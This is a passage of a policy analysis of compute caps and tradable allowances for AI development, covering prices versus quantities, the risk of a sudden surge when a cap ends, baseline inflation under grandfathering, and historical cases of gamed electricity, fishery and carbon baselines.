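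A sensible law would probably combine these approaches. The cap would fall on a published schedule, with an extra cut if measured capability rose by more than a set amount, and a regulator could tighten it further in an emergency. Raising the cap would require a slower procedure involving more people, because a cap that is too strict for three months does less lasting damage than one that allows a dangerous model.

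### Limiting the quantity or setting a price

A government could also tax compute instead of capping it, and let companies decide how much to use. Lifland and colleagues list taxes and subsidies among the alternatives to their limits. The economist Martin Weitzman explained in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) when each approach works better.

A tax sets the price of using compute but leaves the quantity uncertain, while a cap limits the quantity but leaves the price uncertain. Suppose companies use 100 units of compute and the government wants them to use 90, which it expects a tax of $10 a unit to achieve. If cutting back costs companies twice as much as expected, they cut only five units under the tax and pay it on the other 95. Under a cap of 90 units, they still cut ten, but giving up the last one costs them $20.

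Which mistake is worse depends on how quickly the costs and benefits change. In Weitzman's simplest case, where uncertainty shifts the whole cost curve up or down, the advantage of a price over a quantity limit is:

advantage = σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

Here σ² is the variance of the shift. The cost of each additional unit cut rises at rate *c*, and its benefit falls at rate *b*. If *c* is larger, the government should set a price, because forcing companies to make a few very expensive cuts does more harm than letting them use a little too much. If *b* is larger, the government should limit the quantity.

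For energy use and emissions, this favours a price, because an extra tonne of carbon dioxide does about as much damage whether companies emit slightly more or slightly less than planned that year. But if a little extra research compute could start runaway self-improvement, even a small overshoot might be catastrophic, which favours a cap. Developers that believe they are in a race might also pay almost any tax rather than use less compute.

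Two problems weaken the argument for a cap. First, nobody knows at what level compute becomes dangerous. If it could be anywhere between 50 and 500 units, each extra unit adds only a little to the expected harm, even though crossing that level would be a disaster. Second, a cap fixes only the physical quantity of compute. The capability that this compute permits still depends on algorithms, so the government gets less certainty than Weitzman's model assumes.

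Cap-and-trade, in which companies buy and sell a fixed total of allowances, can combine a cap with a price. If the government sets a minimum and maximum price, the scheme works like a cap while the price is between them and like a tax when it reaches either one. In the example, the government issues 90 allowances and sets a minimum of $5 and a maximum of $20. If cutting back cost three times as much as expected, the price would rise to $30 without the maximum, so the government would sell about three extra allowances at $20. If cutting back cost only a quarter as much as expected, the price would fall to $2.50 without the minimum, so the government would buy back allowances at $5 until companies used only 80 units.

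Selling unlimited extra allowances at $20 would defeat the purpose of a cap meant to prevent a catastrophe. The government could instead sell only a small, fixed reserve. The minimum price doesn't have this problem, because it makes the cap stricter when cutting back is cheap.

### When a delay is worth most

Lifland and colleagues point out that a constant percentage limit adds most of its delay early, when delay is worth least. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI would take 12 months to get through an early stage of development, three months for a middle stage and one month for a final, most dangerous stage. A limit that made every stage take three times as long would add 24 months to the early stage, six to the middle stage and only two to the final one.

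A limit that grew stricter over time could make better use of the same 32-month delay. For example, it could add six months to the early stage (making it 1.5 times as long), 12 months to the middle stage (five times as long) and 14 months to the final stage (15 times as long). Companies would then have over a year to use highly capable AI systems for safety research, and governments would have that time to respond to what those systems were doing.

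There are still reasons to start early. Lifland and colleagues point out that a government that plans to wait may change its mind, or reach agreement only after more dangerous systems exist. An early limit sets a precedent and gives auditors practice. Any models that foreign governments steal while companies improve their security would also be less capable. Lifland and colleagues disagree with one another about whether a strict limit should start now, but they all support a moderate trial.

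In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that, from January 2027, developers use at most 15% of their compute for capability research. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid burst of self-improvement by AI systems) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

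A simple calculation gives about the same delay. The company in their example spends 64% of its compute on capability research, so a 15% limit would cut that research to less than a quarter of its size. Kumar and Manning forecast that the compute used for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year. A company whose compute grew at that rate would return to its original amount of capability research in about a year, while still obeying the limit. To hold the research at its reduced size, the limit would have to fall to about 3.7% after one year and 0.9% after two.

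### The jump when a cap ends

If companies keep buying chips that they can't use for research under a cap, they may be able to switch a huge stock of them to research on the day the cap ends. The AI Futures Project calls this stock "dry tinder".

The problem is especially serious in Plan A, which would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 but let countries keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the pause could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

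The stock of chips also makes the deal more likely to collapse. A government that fears its rival could secretly build superintelligence within a week has a reason to try to build it first. How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. Forethought argues that if an intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, a faster one could hardly increase the risk. But if the risk were 10% because a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow, the extra chips could raise it greatly.

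Plan A would let each country destroy the other's compute. The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its data centres in Canada. The chips would stop working without regular permission from the rival country. If either side broke the deal, the other would cut off the violator's chips and destroy its data centres.

Forethought doubts that this would work. The victim might take days to discover a violation, by which time the explosion could be over. The violator might also defend its data centres, or copy its models elsewhere before the data centres were destroyed. Most seriously, the victim might not go through with the attack, since the violator would destroy the victim's data centres in return. Fear of retaliation, which discourages the first attack in a nuclear standoff, would here discourage the victim from punishing a violation. To keep the violator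 from rebuilding, the victim would also have to destroy the violator's chip factories and robots, and would lose its own in return.

Forethought leans towards capping hardware instead. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software, so there would be no growing stock of chips to release. One drawback is that new algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Progress through software is also probably less safe, because developers with less compute may turn from large models that reason in readable text to smaller models whose reasoning people can't read. Forethought still prefers to start with the hardware cap because it is easier to reverse. A government can allow more chips later, but would find it very hard to persuade anyone to destroy existing ones.

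A domestic limit carries a smaller version of the same risk. When a 15% limit on capability research ended, a company could go back to using 64% of its compute for that research, multiplying its research compute by about 4.3 overnight. By the AI Futures Project's ratio, that would make progress nearly three times as fast. A limit that froze research at a fixed number of FLOP would allow a bigger jump. If the company's total compute grew 4.1-fold a year, it could multiply its research compute by about 17 when the limit ended after two years, making progress about seven times as fast. A law could avoid the jump by raising the limit in monthly steps, but this would help only if the limit ended as planned, rather than because a court struck it down or a company stopped obeying it.

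## How a baseline drawn from past use changes behaviour

A cap can change how much compute firms use before it begins and after it ends. If a firm's future allowance depends on its current use, each unit it uses now earns it part of a later allowance, which makes that unit cheaper. This incentive can cancel most of the cap's effect or have no effect at all, depending mainly on whether the base period is already over.

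### A cap-and-trade scheme for inference

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose free, tradable allowances for the computing that AI companies do to serve customers. They want to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. Every firm above a certain size would take part. It could sell spare allowances or save them for later years, and would pay a heavy penalty for using more than it held. Bornstein and Bedi leave out training because they fear that a cap on all development would damage leading research. They make the allowances free because they expect companies to move abroad rather than buy them.

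Existing carbon markets mostly use one of two formulas to share out free allowances. The formula for grandfathering is:

A = γ × H

Here A is the number of allowances a firm receives, H is its use in a past base period, and γ (gamma) is a fraction between 0 and 1, such as 0.9. The formula for benchmark allocation is:

A = O × B × C

O is the firm's output and B is the benchmark, a standard amount of the capped input per unit of output. C is an assistance factor, normally 1. The regulator can, for example, raise it for a firm that uses clean energy or lower it for one that broke the rules last year. If the benchmark is 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, a steelmaker that produces 1,000 tonnes gets 1,500 allowances, however much it emits. If it finds a cleaner process, it keeps all 1,500 and can sell the ones it doesn't need.

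Bornstein and Bedi choose the benchmark formula, but they count the FLOPs a firm uses as its output. Their benchmark is the power needed per FLOP (strictly, it should be energy). If E is the firm's own energy use per FLOP, its allowances let it perform this many FLOPs:

F = A ÷ E = O × C × B ÷ E

If C is 1 and the firm exactly matches the benchmark, F equals O, so the firm may do as much computing as it did before. This is like giving the steelmaker allowances for the coal it burned instead of the steel it made. A company benefits from installing chips that use less energy per FLOP, but if it redesigns its model to answer the same questions with half the FLOPs, it will get half the allowances. This is strange because the paper's main example of efficiency is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer it praises for model designs that need much less computing.

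### The two theorems

To show that their scheme reduces computing, Bornstein and Bedi compare a firm's choices with and without it. Let x be the number of FLOPs the firm uses for inference in a year, counted in some convenient unit. Without a cap, the firm chooses x to maximise:

u = −x^(−k) − a × x

The term x^(−k) stands for the model's errors, which become rarer as the firm uses more compute, and k sets how quickly they do so. The cost of one unit, mostly electricity and cooling, is a. The firm keeps adding compute until the benefit of one more unit, k × x^(−k−1), has fallen to a. Solving for x gives the first theorem:

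x* = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))

Under the scheme, the firm receives allowances for F units and can sell y of them at a price of b each. If y is negative, it buys. Its use and its sales together can't exceed F, so it now maximises:

u = −x^(−k) − a × x + b × y

Every unit the firm uses is a unit it can't sell, so the full cost of using one is a + b. This gives the second theorem:

x* = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1)), and y* = F − x*

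Since b is positive, the firm uses less than it would without a cap. For example, if k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, its use falls from 10 units to 7.07, or by 29%. If it received nine allowances, it would sell 1.93 of them.

The theorems hold within the model, but the model fixes the price of an allowance and does not require sales to match purchases. If every firm were identical and received nine allowances, each would want to sell 1.93 at a price of 0.01, and none would want to buy. For sales to match purchases, the price would have to fall to about 0.0023, and each firm would then use exactly nine units. Use falls to 7.07 only if the regulator issues that many allowances per firm or an outside market sets the price at 0.01.

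### When this year's use counts next year

The theorems also cover only a single year, with F taken as given. Yet Bornstein and Bedi would base F on the firm's own computing, and they mention the EU's two-year rolling average as an example of how to measure output. The calculations below extend the model to later years and are not in their paper.

Suppose that each unit a firm uses this year earns it 0.9 of an allowance next year, as it would for an average firm if the regulator set the benchmark 10% below the industry's average energy use per FLOP. If the firm values next year's money at 0.95 of this year's, each unit it uses brings back 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 of an allowance. The cost of using one more unit is then:

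a + b × (1 − 0.855) = 0.01145

At that cost the firm uses about 9.35 units, so the cap reduces its computing by 6.5% instead of 29%. Averaging the baseline over two years hardly helps, because each unit counts for half as much but in two years instead of one. Use falls only to 9.26 units.

The result is worse for firms with efficient chips. If a firm's energy use per FLOP is 20% below the benchmark, each unit it uses earns 1.25 allowances next year. The firm would use about 11 units, more than it would with no cap.

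Economists analysed this problem when the EU began trading carbon allowances. In *Impact of the Allowance Allocation on Prices and Efficiency*, Neuhoff, Grubb and Keats (2005) defined the cost of emitting a tonne as today's allowance price minus the discounted value of the free allowances the emitter will later receive for that tonne. They then simulated Britain's power sector at fixed allowance prices. When emitters received 0.7 of a free allowance for each tonne they had emitted in the previous trading period, the scheme lost half its effect on emissions because old coal plants stayed open longer. When they received 0.35 of an allowance per tonne, it lost about a quarter.

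How the regulator measures output matters a great deal. *Allocation, Incentives and Distortions* (Neuhoff, Keats Martínez and Sato, 2006) later simulated giving every British power station 0.35 allowances for each megawatt-hour it had produced in the previous period. Emissions were almost the same as if the government had auctioned all the allowances. But when coal plants received 0.75 per megawatt-hour and gas plants 0.35, emissions were significantly higher, because owners now earned extra allowances for choosing the more polluting fuel. Counting FLOPs as output is closer to this second version, while counting answers served would be closer to the first, although it would still encourage firms to produce more answers.

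### The rush before a base year ends

The incentive is strongest just before a cap begins. Suppose the government announces in January that next year each firm will get 90% of what it uses this year. Firms don't yet need allowances, so using one more unit costs only 0.01, and it earns 0.855 of an allowance worth 0.01 next year. The net cost is:

0.01 − 0.00855 = 0.00145

The same firm would raise its use from 10 units to about 26, counting only one year of allowances. If the base year determined allowances for two years, each extra unit would earn back more than it cost, and the firm would run every chip it could get.

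Firms can rush to raise their baselines before the government announces anything, because they respond to what they expect. Neuhoff and colleagues suppose that a European power company in 2004 saw a 50% chance that its emissions that year would affect its free allowances from 2008. If they did, each tonne emitted would earn 0.7 of an allowance, with allowances worth €20 each. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year for five years, the expected reward for emitting a tonne in 2004, a year before the scheme started, comes to about €4.10.

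AI companies could probably inflate their baselines more easily than power companies could. A power station has to find a buyer for extra electricity, but an AI developer can run pointless calculations on its own chips overnight. It can also have its chatbot reason for longer before every answer, which an auditor would find hard to call waste.

### Competing for a fixed total

The rise to 26 units is based on the assumption that each extra unit earns 0.9 of an allowance, however many units other firms use. A regulator that has fixed the total number of allowances can't guarantee that. If ten equal firms all double their use, each still gets a tenth of the allowances.

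Economists model this as a contest in which each firm's share of a prize equals its share of total spending. Suppose N equal firms compete for allowances worth V. A firm that spends 1% more raises its share by only (N − 1)/N of a percent, because its own spending also raises the total. It stops when another dollar of spending would bring in just a dollar's worth of allowances. Adding up what all the firms spend gives:

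total spent to qualify = V × (N − 1) ÷ N

Two firms would together spend half the value of the allowances, and ten would spend 90%. If the allowances were worth $1 billion, the ten firms would spend $900 million on computing they did only to qualify, and each would get the same tenth of the allowances it would have had without that computing.

In Bornstein and Bedi's model, suppose ten firms compete for a total of 70.7 allowances, the amount at which the price is 0.01. If the base year determines one year of allowances, each firm raises its use from 10 units to about 13.5, and the waste equals about 13% of the allowances' value. If it determines ten years of allowances, each firm uses about 50 units, and the waste equals about 60% of their value. These waste figures are upper limits, because extra computing is usually of some use and firms don't have unlimited chips.

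Firms rarely have equal costs. In a contest between two firms, one that can do extra computing at half the other's cost wins two-thirds of the allowances. A developer with idle chips and cheap electricity would therefore win more allowances than its rival, even if its customers needed no more computing.

Once the cap is in force, firms can't exceed the total, so they bid up the price of allowances instead. If ten equal firms share a fixed total in proportion to last year's use, each extra unit a firm uses again earns it about 0.9 of an allowance the next year, which is worth 0.855 of an allowance today. A firm will therefore pay about 6.9 times the normal price (1 ÷ (1 − 0.855)). Total use stays at 70.7 units, but the price of an allowance rises from 0.01 to 0.069.

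In *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, Lange and Böhringer (2003) show that a rolling baseline can be efficient. If the total is fixed and all firms follow the same rule, the higher allowance price offsets the reward for using more, and each firm cuts as much as it would under a fixed baseline. If an outside market sets the price, nothing offsets the reward, and the best rule does not depend on what firms did earlier. *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering* likewise finds that a rolling baseline affects firms' decisions to enter or leave a closed market much as a fixed one does.

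This defence is fragile. *Incentives and quota prices in an emission trading scheme with updating* finds that prices would most likely be several times the cost of making one more cut, unless the government auctioned a large share of the allowances or gave them out regardless of use. If cuts get more expensive too quickly, no price can balance the market efficiently. If the government has set a price ceiling by promising to sell extra allowances at twice the normal price, a nearly sevenfold price rise will trigger those sales and raise the cap. Bornstein and Bedi would also let firms save allowances for later years, which changes when firms make their cuts.

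Basing allowances on recent use also causes a problem when two countries share a cap and only one of them does it. Firms in that country will pay more for allowances, because using them earns more allowances the next year, so they buy them from firms in the other country. Total use doesn't change, but the other country makes cuts that the first could have made more cheaply. Neuhoff and colleagues describe this as a kind of free-riding.

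Some evidence favours rolling baselines. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) summarises a study by Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan of ways to limit greenhouse gases without driving production abroad. When each tonne of carbon dioxide did less than $40 of damage, every method they compared cost society more than it saved. Auctions and fixed grandfathering, which made firms bear the full cost of complying, caused the largest losses, and a rolling baseline caused smaller ones. If inference would move abroad under a strict cap, as Bornstein and Bedi fear, a rule that makes it cheaper to stay may do less harm. This would justify giving allowances for answers served, but not for FLOPs.

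### Why a closed baseline leaves current use alone

In the second theorem, the formula for x* doesn't contain F. Two identical firms that receive 15 and five allowances will both use 7.07 units, with the first selling its spare allowances and the second buying the extra it needs. The first firm is richer by the value of ten allowances, but both face the same choice about the next unit of computing, since using it means either buying an allowance or giving up a sale. As Resources' *Economics and Politics in California* explains, David Montgomery proved in 1972 that under cap-and-trade in general, who receives the allowances at the start affects neither total emissions nor which firms end up making the cuts.

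A baseline from a closed period has this property because nothing a firm does now can change it. But firms also have to believe that the government won't choose a new base period later. The table shows how doubts about this affect the firm in the example, with the allowance price fixed at 0.01. In the middle column, the cap has not started and firms wonder whether this year will become the base year. In the last column, the cap is in force and they wonder whether the government will reset it.

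| Chance that this year's use will count | Use in the year before the cap | Use in a year under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7.07 |
| 25% | 11.3 | 7.48 |
| 50% | 13.2 | 7.97 |
| 75% | 16.7 | 8.58 |
| Certain | 26.3 | 9.35 |

Even if the government keeps its promise, a firm that sees a 50% chance of a reset will make less than three-quarters of the cut.

When credit is tight, firms also depart from what Montgomery's theorem predicts. Suppose a start-up needs seven units, receives two allowances and can borrow only enough to buy three more. It will use five units, however valuable the other two would have been. An older company with spare allowances doesn't face this limit. A rolling baseline makes the problem worse, because the start-up has to pay the inflated price now and wait a year for the allowances its use will earn.

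If firms may not trade at all, the baseline determines how much compute each can use. Suppose two identical firms would each like to use ten units, but the second held back to five in the base year. A cap at 90% of past use allows the first firm 9 units and the second 4.5. In Bornstein and Bedi's model, one more unit is worth four times as much to the second firm as to the first, but the second firm cannot legally buy one.

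Most of the 2026 proposals to slow AI research don't allow trading. Larsen and Dean's, for example, limits capability research to 15% of each company's own current compute, so it has a rolling baseline without even a year's delay. A company at the limit that wants to use one more unit of compute for research has to use about 5.7 more units for something else. It could do that by giving away inference that customers barely value.

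A closed baseline can also lose its effect if the allowances come with conditions. Some European countries gave allowances only to power stations that stayed available or ran for a minimum number of hours. Neuhoff and colleagues point out that an owner would keep a plant open at a loss, as long as the allowances were worth more than the loss. If a regulator tied AI allowances to particular data centres, developers would have the same reason to keep old, inefficient chips running.

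### Holding back to avoid a harder target

Firms may also hide what they can do. If a regulator responds to good performance by setting a harder target, a firm gains from performing worse. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes the firm's trade-off, in which better performance brings a reward now but a more ambitious target later. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* gives the example of factories in planned economies, where a manager who met the plan got a higher target the next year. It also cites studies of workers who limited their output for similar reasons.

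Suppose a company needs 100 units of computing a year to serve its customers and receives 95 allowances. For $50 it could develop a more efficient model that needs only 80 units. If allowances cost $1 each and the company keeps its 95 for five years, the new model saves it $20 a year, because it no longer has to buy 5 allowances and can sell 15. That is $100 in total, so the model is worth developing. But suppose the regulator will cut the company's allowances to 80 after the first year, once it sees that the company can manage with that many. The model then saves $20 in the first year but only $5 in each of the next four, because the company has no spare allowances to sell. The total saving of $40 is less than the $50 cost, so the company doesn't develop the model.

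*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) attributes the ratchet effect to a planner who doesn't commit to future rules. The planner can't tell whether a firm is highly productive, and has to pay enough for even an unproductive firm to keep operating. This leaves a productive firm with a profit, which is larger if the planner thinks the firm is probably unproductive. A firm that produces a lot in the first year reveals that it is productive and gets a tougher deal in the second. To persuade it to do so anyway, the planner may have to offer a bigger first-year bonus than would otherwise make sense. Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied the same problem for a series of short contracts, each written in light of what the last one revealed.

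A regulator who hands out compute allowances according to apparent need would face a problem similar to one in planned economies, where firms hide their ability by producing too little. Companies would hide how little compute they need by using too much. If the regulator can't tell whether a company needs 60 units or 100, a company that needs 60 could run another 40 units of pointless work for $12, receive 100 allowances the next year, and sell the 40 it doesn't need for $40.

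Under a cap that tightens when models improve, a company could instead delay submitting its best model for testing until the regulator had set the next year's limit. This may be harmless if the company leaves the model unfinished, since the cap is meant to slow progress. But it's dangerous if the company finishes the model and keeps it for its own research.

It's difficult to say how large the ratchet effect is in practice. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) show that the tests in earlier studies of managers can find the effect even where it doesn't exist. The theory still gives a good reason to avoid resetting targets after good performance, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of what AI companies would do.

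### Whether past use is a fair basis

Defenders of grandfathering argue that firms and their customers have planned around existing rules. *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024) describes it as a disputed principle of justice, but one that accounts for the value of current economic activity and the harm to people in some regions if that activity suddenly stops. Bornstein and Bedi make a similar case for AI. They think it would be unfair to give OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, the same number of allowances as a small company like Harvey AI, because OpenAI would have to turn users away.

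Past use is also easy to measure and reflects differences that a regulator might overlook. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) gives the example of dry regions, which may reasonably need a larger share of a water budget. Similarly, a company that generates video needs more computing per customer than one that answers questions in text.

The same paper warns that grandfathering may give the largest budgets to those who overused a resource in the past. Suppose two companies each serve a million customers with equally good chatbots. One has invested in efficient models and uses 50 units, while the other uses 100. If each company receives allowances for 90% of its past use, the efficient one gets 45 and the wasteful one gets 90. The efficient company has to buy five more to maintain its service. The wasteful one can copy its rival's methods, use 50 units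 and sell the other 40 allowances.

A company that slows down for safety reasons would lose out in the same way. If a later law based R&D allowances on use in the last quarter of 2026, Anthropic's decision to put off pretraining its next flagship model until January would permanently reduce its share of them. Companies that expect such a law have a reason not to pause voluntarily.

*A price on warming with a supply chain directed market* (2020) rejects free allowances because they entrench old behaviour and give existing firms an advantage over new ones. It suggests firms could even owe permits for everything they had emitted since a past year, such as 2010. Applied to AI, this would make the heaviest past users pay the most, but it would also charge companies for computing that was legal and unrestricted at the time.

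The case for basing allowances on past use is strongest when they protect customers who already depend on a service. It's much weaker for research, where the companies with the most past use may have done the most to create the risk that the cap is meant to reduce. Past investments can justify some help, but only for a while, because a company that bought chips in 2025 will replace most of them within several years anyway. A company that buys more after learning about the cap can't claim to have been surprised by it. These arguments support temporary allowances based on a closed period rather than a rolling baseline, which keeps rewarding use long after everyone knows about the cap.

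### Choosing the base period

The safest base period is one that ended before companies expected a cap. For a law passed in 2027, that would probably mean 2025, since the open letter on pacing appeared in July 2026 and California proposed its cap in November. An older base year gives a less accurate picture of a fast-growing industry, but it doesn't have to make the cap stricter, because the government can use 2025 to decide each company's share and set the total separately. It would still need a different arrangement for companies that started after 2025.

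Averaging several years reduces the reward for inflating any one of them. In the earlier example, use rose from 10 units to 26 in the year before the cap. It would rise only to about 11.8 if that year were one of three in a base period that then closed for good. For the first trading period, which began in 2005, most EU countries used an average of three to five years between 1990 and 2002. But averaging hurts companies that grew quickly. A company whose use rose from 1 unit to 4 and then 16 has an average of 7, while one that used 16 units every year has an average of 16. Letting each company count its year of highest use from a closed period would treat growing companies better, and would also protect one that had held back in only one of those years.

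A company can still misreport its 2025 use after the year has ended, so the regulator should rely on records that someone else produced at the time for another purpose, such as electricity bills and cloud invoices. It should also fix the definition of what counts before it asks for figures. If only inference earned allowances, companies would have an incentive to report much of their 2025 research as inference, for example as customer service.

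Finally, the government has to promise not to choose a new base period, and firms have to believe it. Most American schemes for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides gave out allowances once, for up to 30 years. European governments decided allocations again for each period, and Neuhoff and colleagues doubted that these governments could ignore recent events forever. It was hard to imagine a government in 2011 giving free allowances to a power station that had closed in 2003. In AI, where a leading company may be only a few years old, the pressure to update the base period would come much sooner.

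A government can make the promise easier to keep by fixing each company's share of the allowances while leaving itself free to change the total. A company with 12% of the allowances would still have 12% if the regulator changed the total, and using more compute would not increase its share. Neuhoff and colleagues add that a promise is more credible if the government also explains how it will allocate allowances in later periods. For AI, a law could state that free allowances will shrink every year and end after, say, five years. Firms would then have little reason to increase their compute use ahead of a new base year, because free allowances would soon end.

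## What happened when other industries' quotas followed past use

Regulators have set baselines from past use for electricity, fish, carbon dioxide and refrigerants. The electricity cases give the clearest evidence that participants inflate their baselines when they can, because meters recorded their use hour by hour.

### Paper mills and a baseball stadium

When demand for electricity is high, a grid operator may pay large customers to use less, an arrangement called demand response. Because a meter can't measure power that wasn't used, the operator estimates how much the customer would normally have used, called the baseline, then subtracts the metered use and pays for the difference. A higher baseline therefore earns the customer more money for the same metered use.

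ISO New England, which runs the grid in the northeastern United States, started such a programme in 2005. It set a new customer's baseline for each hour at the average load in that hour over the first five business days. It then updated the baseline daily, using a weighted average of the old baseline and that day's load, but skipped days when it had accepted the customer's offer to cut load. A customer whose offers were accepted every day could therefore keep its first baseline indefinitely.

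Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine with about 400 employees, used roughly 20 megawatts (MW) and generated some of that itself. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) describes how, on its five baseline days in July 2007, the mill turned one generator down by about 3 MW and bought the missing power. It did this shortly before 7 a.m., when the programme's hours began. Its draw from the grid rose from about 16 MW to 19 MW, stayed there until 6 p.m. and then fell back. The extra power cost about $10,000 over the five days.

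Lincoln then ran the generator as usual, which looked like a cut of about 3 MW. It offered this cut on almost every working day at the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The market price was nearly always higher, so the operator accepted the offers, and accepting them also kept the baseline frozen. By early February 2008 Lincoln had received $379,016 without changing its routine.

The much larger Rumford mill, also in Maine, did the same thing. It normally met nearly all of its 95 MW demand from its own generator. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), Rumford cut the generator's output by 30 to 40 MW during its baseline days, at a cost of $120,000, and expected to earn that back within a week. It received $2.84 million in just over six months. The consultancy Competitive Energy Services had proposed the plan. Rumford's senior managers repeatedly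 asked whether it was legitimate, and the consultants told them it was.

Inflating the baseline paid so well because five days of inflated use earned six months of payments. Lincoln spent about $2,000 a day on the inflated use, and Rumford about $24,000. At those rates, Lincoln's gain would have disappeared if the base period had lasted about 190 working days, and Rumford's if it had lasted about 118. The base period needed to deter inflated use grows in proportion to how long the baseline will count. If payments had continued for five years, even a full year of inflated use would have been profitable.

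The frozen baseline complicates the case for closed base periods. On the few days when Lincoln's offers failed, the operator updated its baseline, which fell from 19.39 MW to 17.73 MW in nine steps, losing about half of the excess. Daily updates would have removed the excess within months at most. But they would have penalised honest customers, because each real cut would have lowered the baseline for the next one. Closing a base period fixes this only if participants could not foresee the period. Lincoln and Rumford could, and closing the period locked in their inflated figures.

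Lincoln argued that no rule had told it how to behave on baseline days. It claimed that its generator was unreliable and that switching it off showed the mill's true demand. It also pointed out that the grid operator had its meter data and never objected. The commission replied that Lincoln had only been required to operate normally. It said that cutting the generator during exactly the programme's hours had cost Lincoln money and served no purpose other than raising its baseline.

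### How the cases came to light

Constellation, the company that had enrolled both mills, wrote to Lincoln in January 2008 that some customers might have raised their use while the operator, ISO New England, was setting their baselines. Within weeks ISO New England proposed raising the minimum price for offers. The minimum rose from $50 to $121, and Lincoln's offers stopped succeeding. The operator chose this remedy partly because designing and approving a new baseline method might have taken more than a year. Its market monitors referred Rumford to the commission, and the hourly meter readings then showed when each mill's purchases had jumped.

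The third case involved PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States. PJM let customers measure a cut in their electricity use against their own use in the two hours before an emergency. On 24 September 2010 it gave two hours' notice of an emergency. Witnesses in Baltimore told PJM that the floodlights at the Camden Yards baseball park had then come on, although the Orioles weren't playing. Stadium authority staff testified that Enerwise, the firm that managed the stadium's participation, had told them to "turn on everything" they could before such events. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) for Enerwise set a penalty of $780,000 and required $500,000 of improvements to customers' meters and controls. PJM noticed the odd readings in time, so the extra load in 2010 earned nothing. Enerwise also had to return $20,726 because of a separate misstatement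 about the stadium's generators.

Punishing the New England participants took much longer than catching them.

| Participant | Cost of raising the baseline | Money received | Penalty first set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | About $10,000 | $379,016 | $5 million | Agreed to $5 million in 2016 |
| Rumford | $120,000 | $2,836,419 | $10 million | Paid $200,000 beyond what it returned, because it was bankrupt |
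| Competitive Energy Services | None | $166,841 | $7.5 million | Agreed to $708,159 in 2020 |
| Richard Silkman, its managing member | None | Not stated | $1.25 million | Agreed to $600,000 in 2020 |

*FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (Troutman Energy Report, 2013) gives the consultants' original penalties. FERC lists the settlement that replaced them, which came 13 years after the conduct. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) states that Lincoln settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Rumford did the same, except that it admitted the facts.

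These cases show that inflating a baseline can be cheap and very profitable, but not how common the practice was. Nobody knows how many customers did it less visibly, or how many could have done it and didn't.

Baselines can also cause problems when no one manipulates the metered use. In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient and related companies to return about $410 million and pay a $722 million penalty, after finding that their energy-efficiency project had collected payments for savings it did not cause. Any scheme that pays for a reduction has to estimate what would have happened without it. A government that rewarded AI companies for using less compute than they had planned would have to make the same kind of estimate, based only on the companies' own plans.

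### Clam boats that returned to sea

Fisheries regulators have often replaced a race for fish with individual transferable quotas, tradable rights to a share of the permitted catch. The National Academies' *Sharing the Fish* (1999) identifies the fishery for two kinds of clam, surf clams and ocean quahogs, as the first to get such a programme under America's main federal fisheries law. Regulators had previously relied on size limits, annual and quarterly catch limits and, for surf clams, restrictions on fishing time.

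The regulators decided to give the new rights to active vessels, so owners brought vessels back into the clam fishery. Cato Institute's *A Tale of Two Claims* calls this a direct consequence of the decision and reports that it put more pressure on the clams. The regulators settled the formula in 1989, basing each vessel's first allocation on its catch history, and the quotas took effect in 1990. Owners could then sell the rights separately from the boats. Between 1990 and 1995 the median number of active vessels fell to 56.

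Tradable quotas let an owner catch several boats' shares with one boat, so the fleet would have shrunk even if no vessel had returned beforehand. The size of that fall therefore doesn't show how many vessels returned to get quota. The timing and the stated rule support the study's explanation, but some owners may have returned just to catch clams.

The rush also makes the reform look more effective than it was. If idle boats return just before the quotas start, the fishery looks less productive in the last year under the old rules, and the reform gets credit for removing boats that it had attracted. In the earlier example, an AI company raises its use from 10 units to about 26 before a cap and then uses 9.35. A before-and-after comparison would show a cut of 64%, but the true cut, measured from the original 10 units, would be 6.5%.

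By contrast, a witness before Canada's fisheries committee could not recall fishermen investing in bigger boats ahead of individual quotas to win a larger share, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He thought doing so was too risky, and said that people invested in the lobster fleet because they wanted to catch more lobster, not because they expected quotas. His recollection is weaker evidence than a study, but the two are compatible, because sending an existing boat back to sea costs little, while buying a new one is a large investment based on a rule that regulators may still change. The same would apply to a developer deciding whether to run idle chips or build a data centre.

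### Carbon allowances without verified records

When the EU's carbon market started in January 2005, most governments based the first allowances on years that were already over, but they had no verified figures for individual plants. The first such figures appeared on 15 May 2006.

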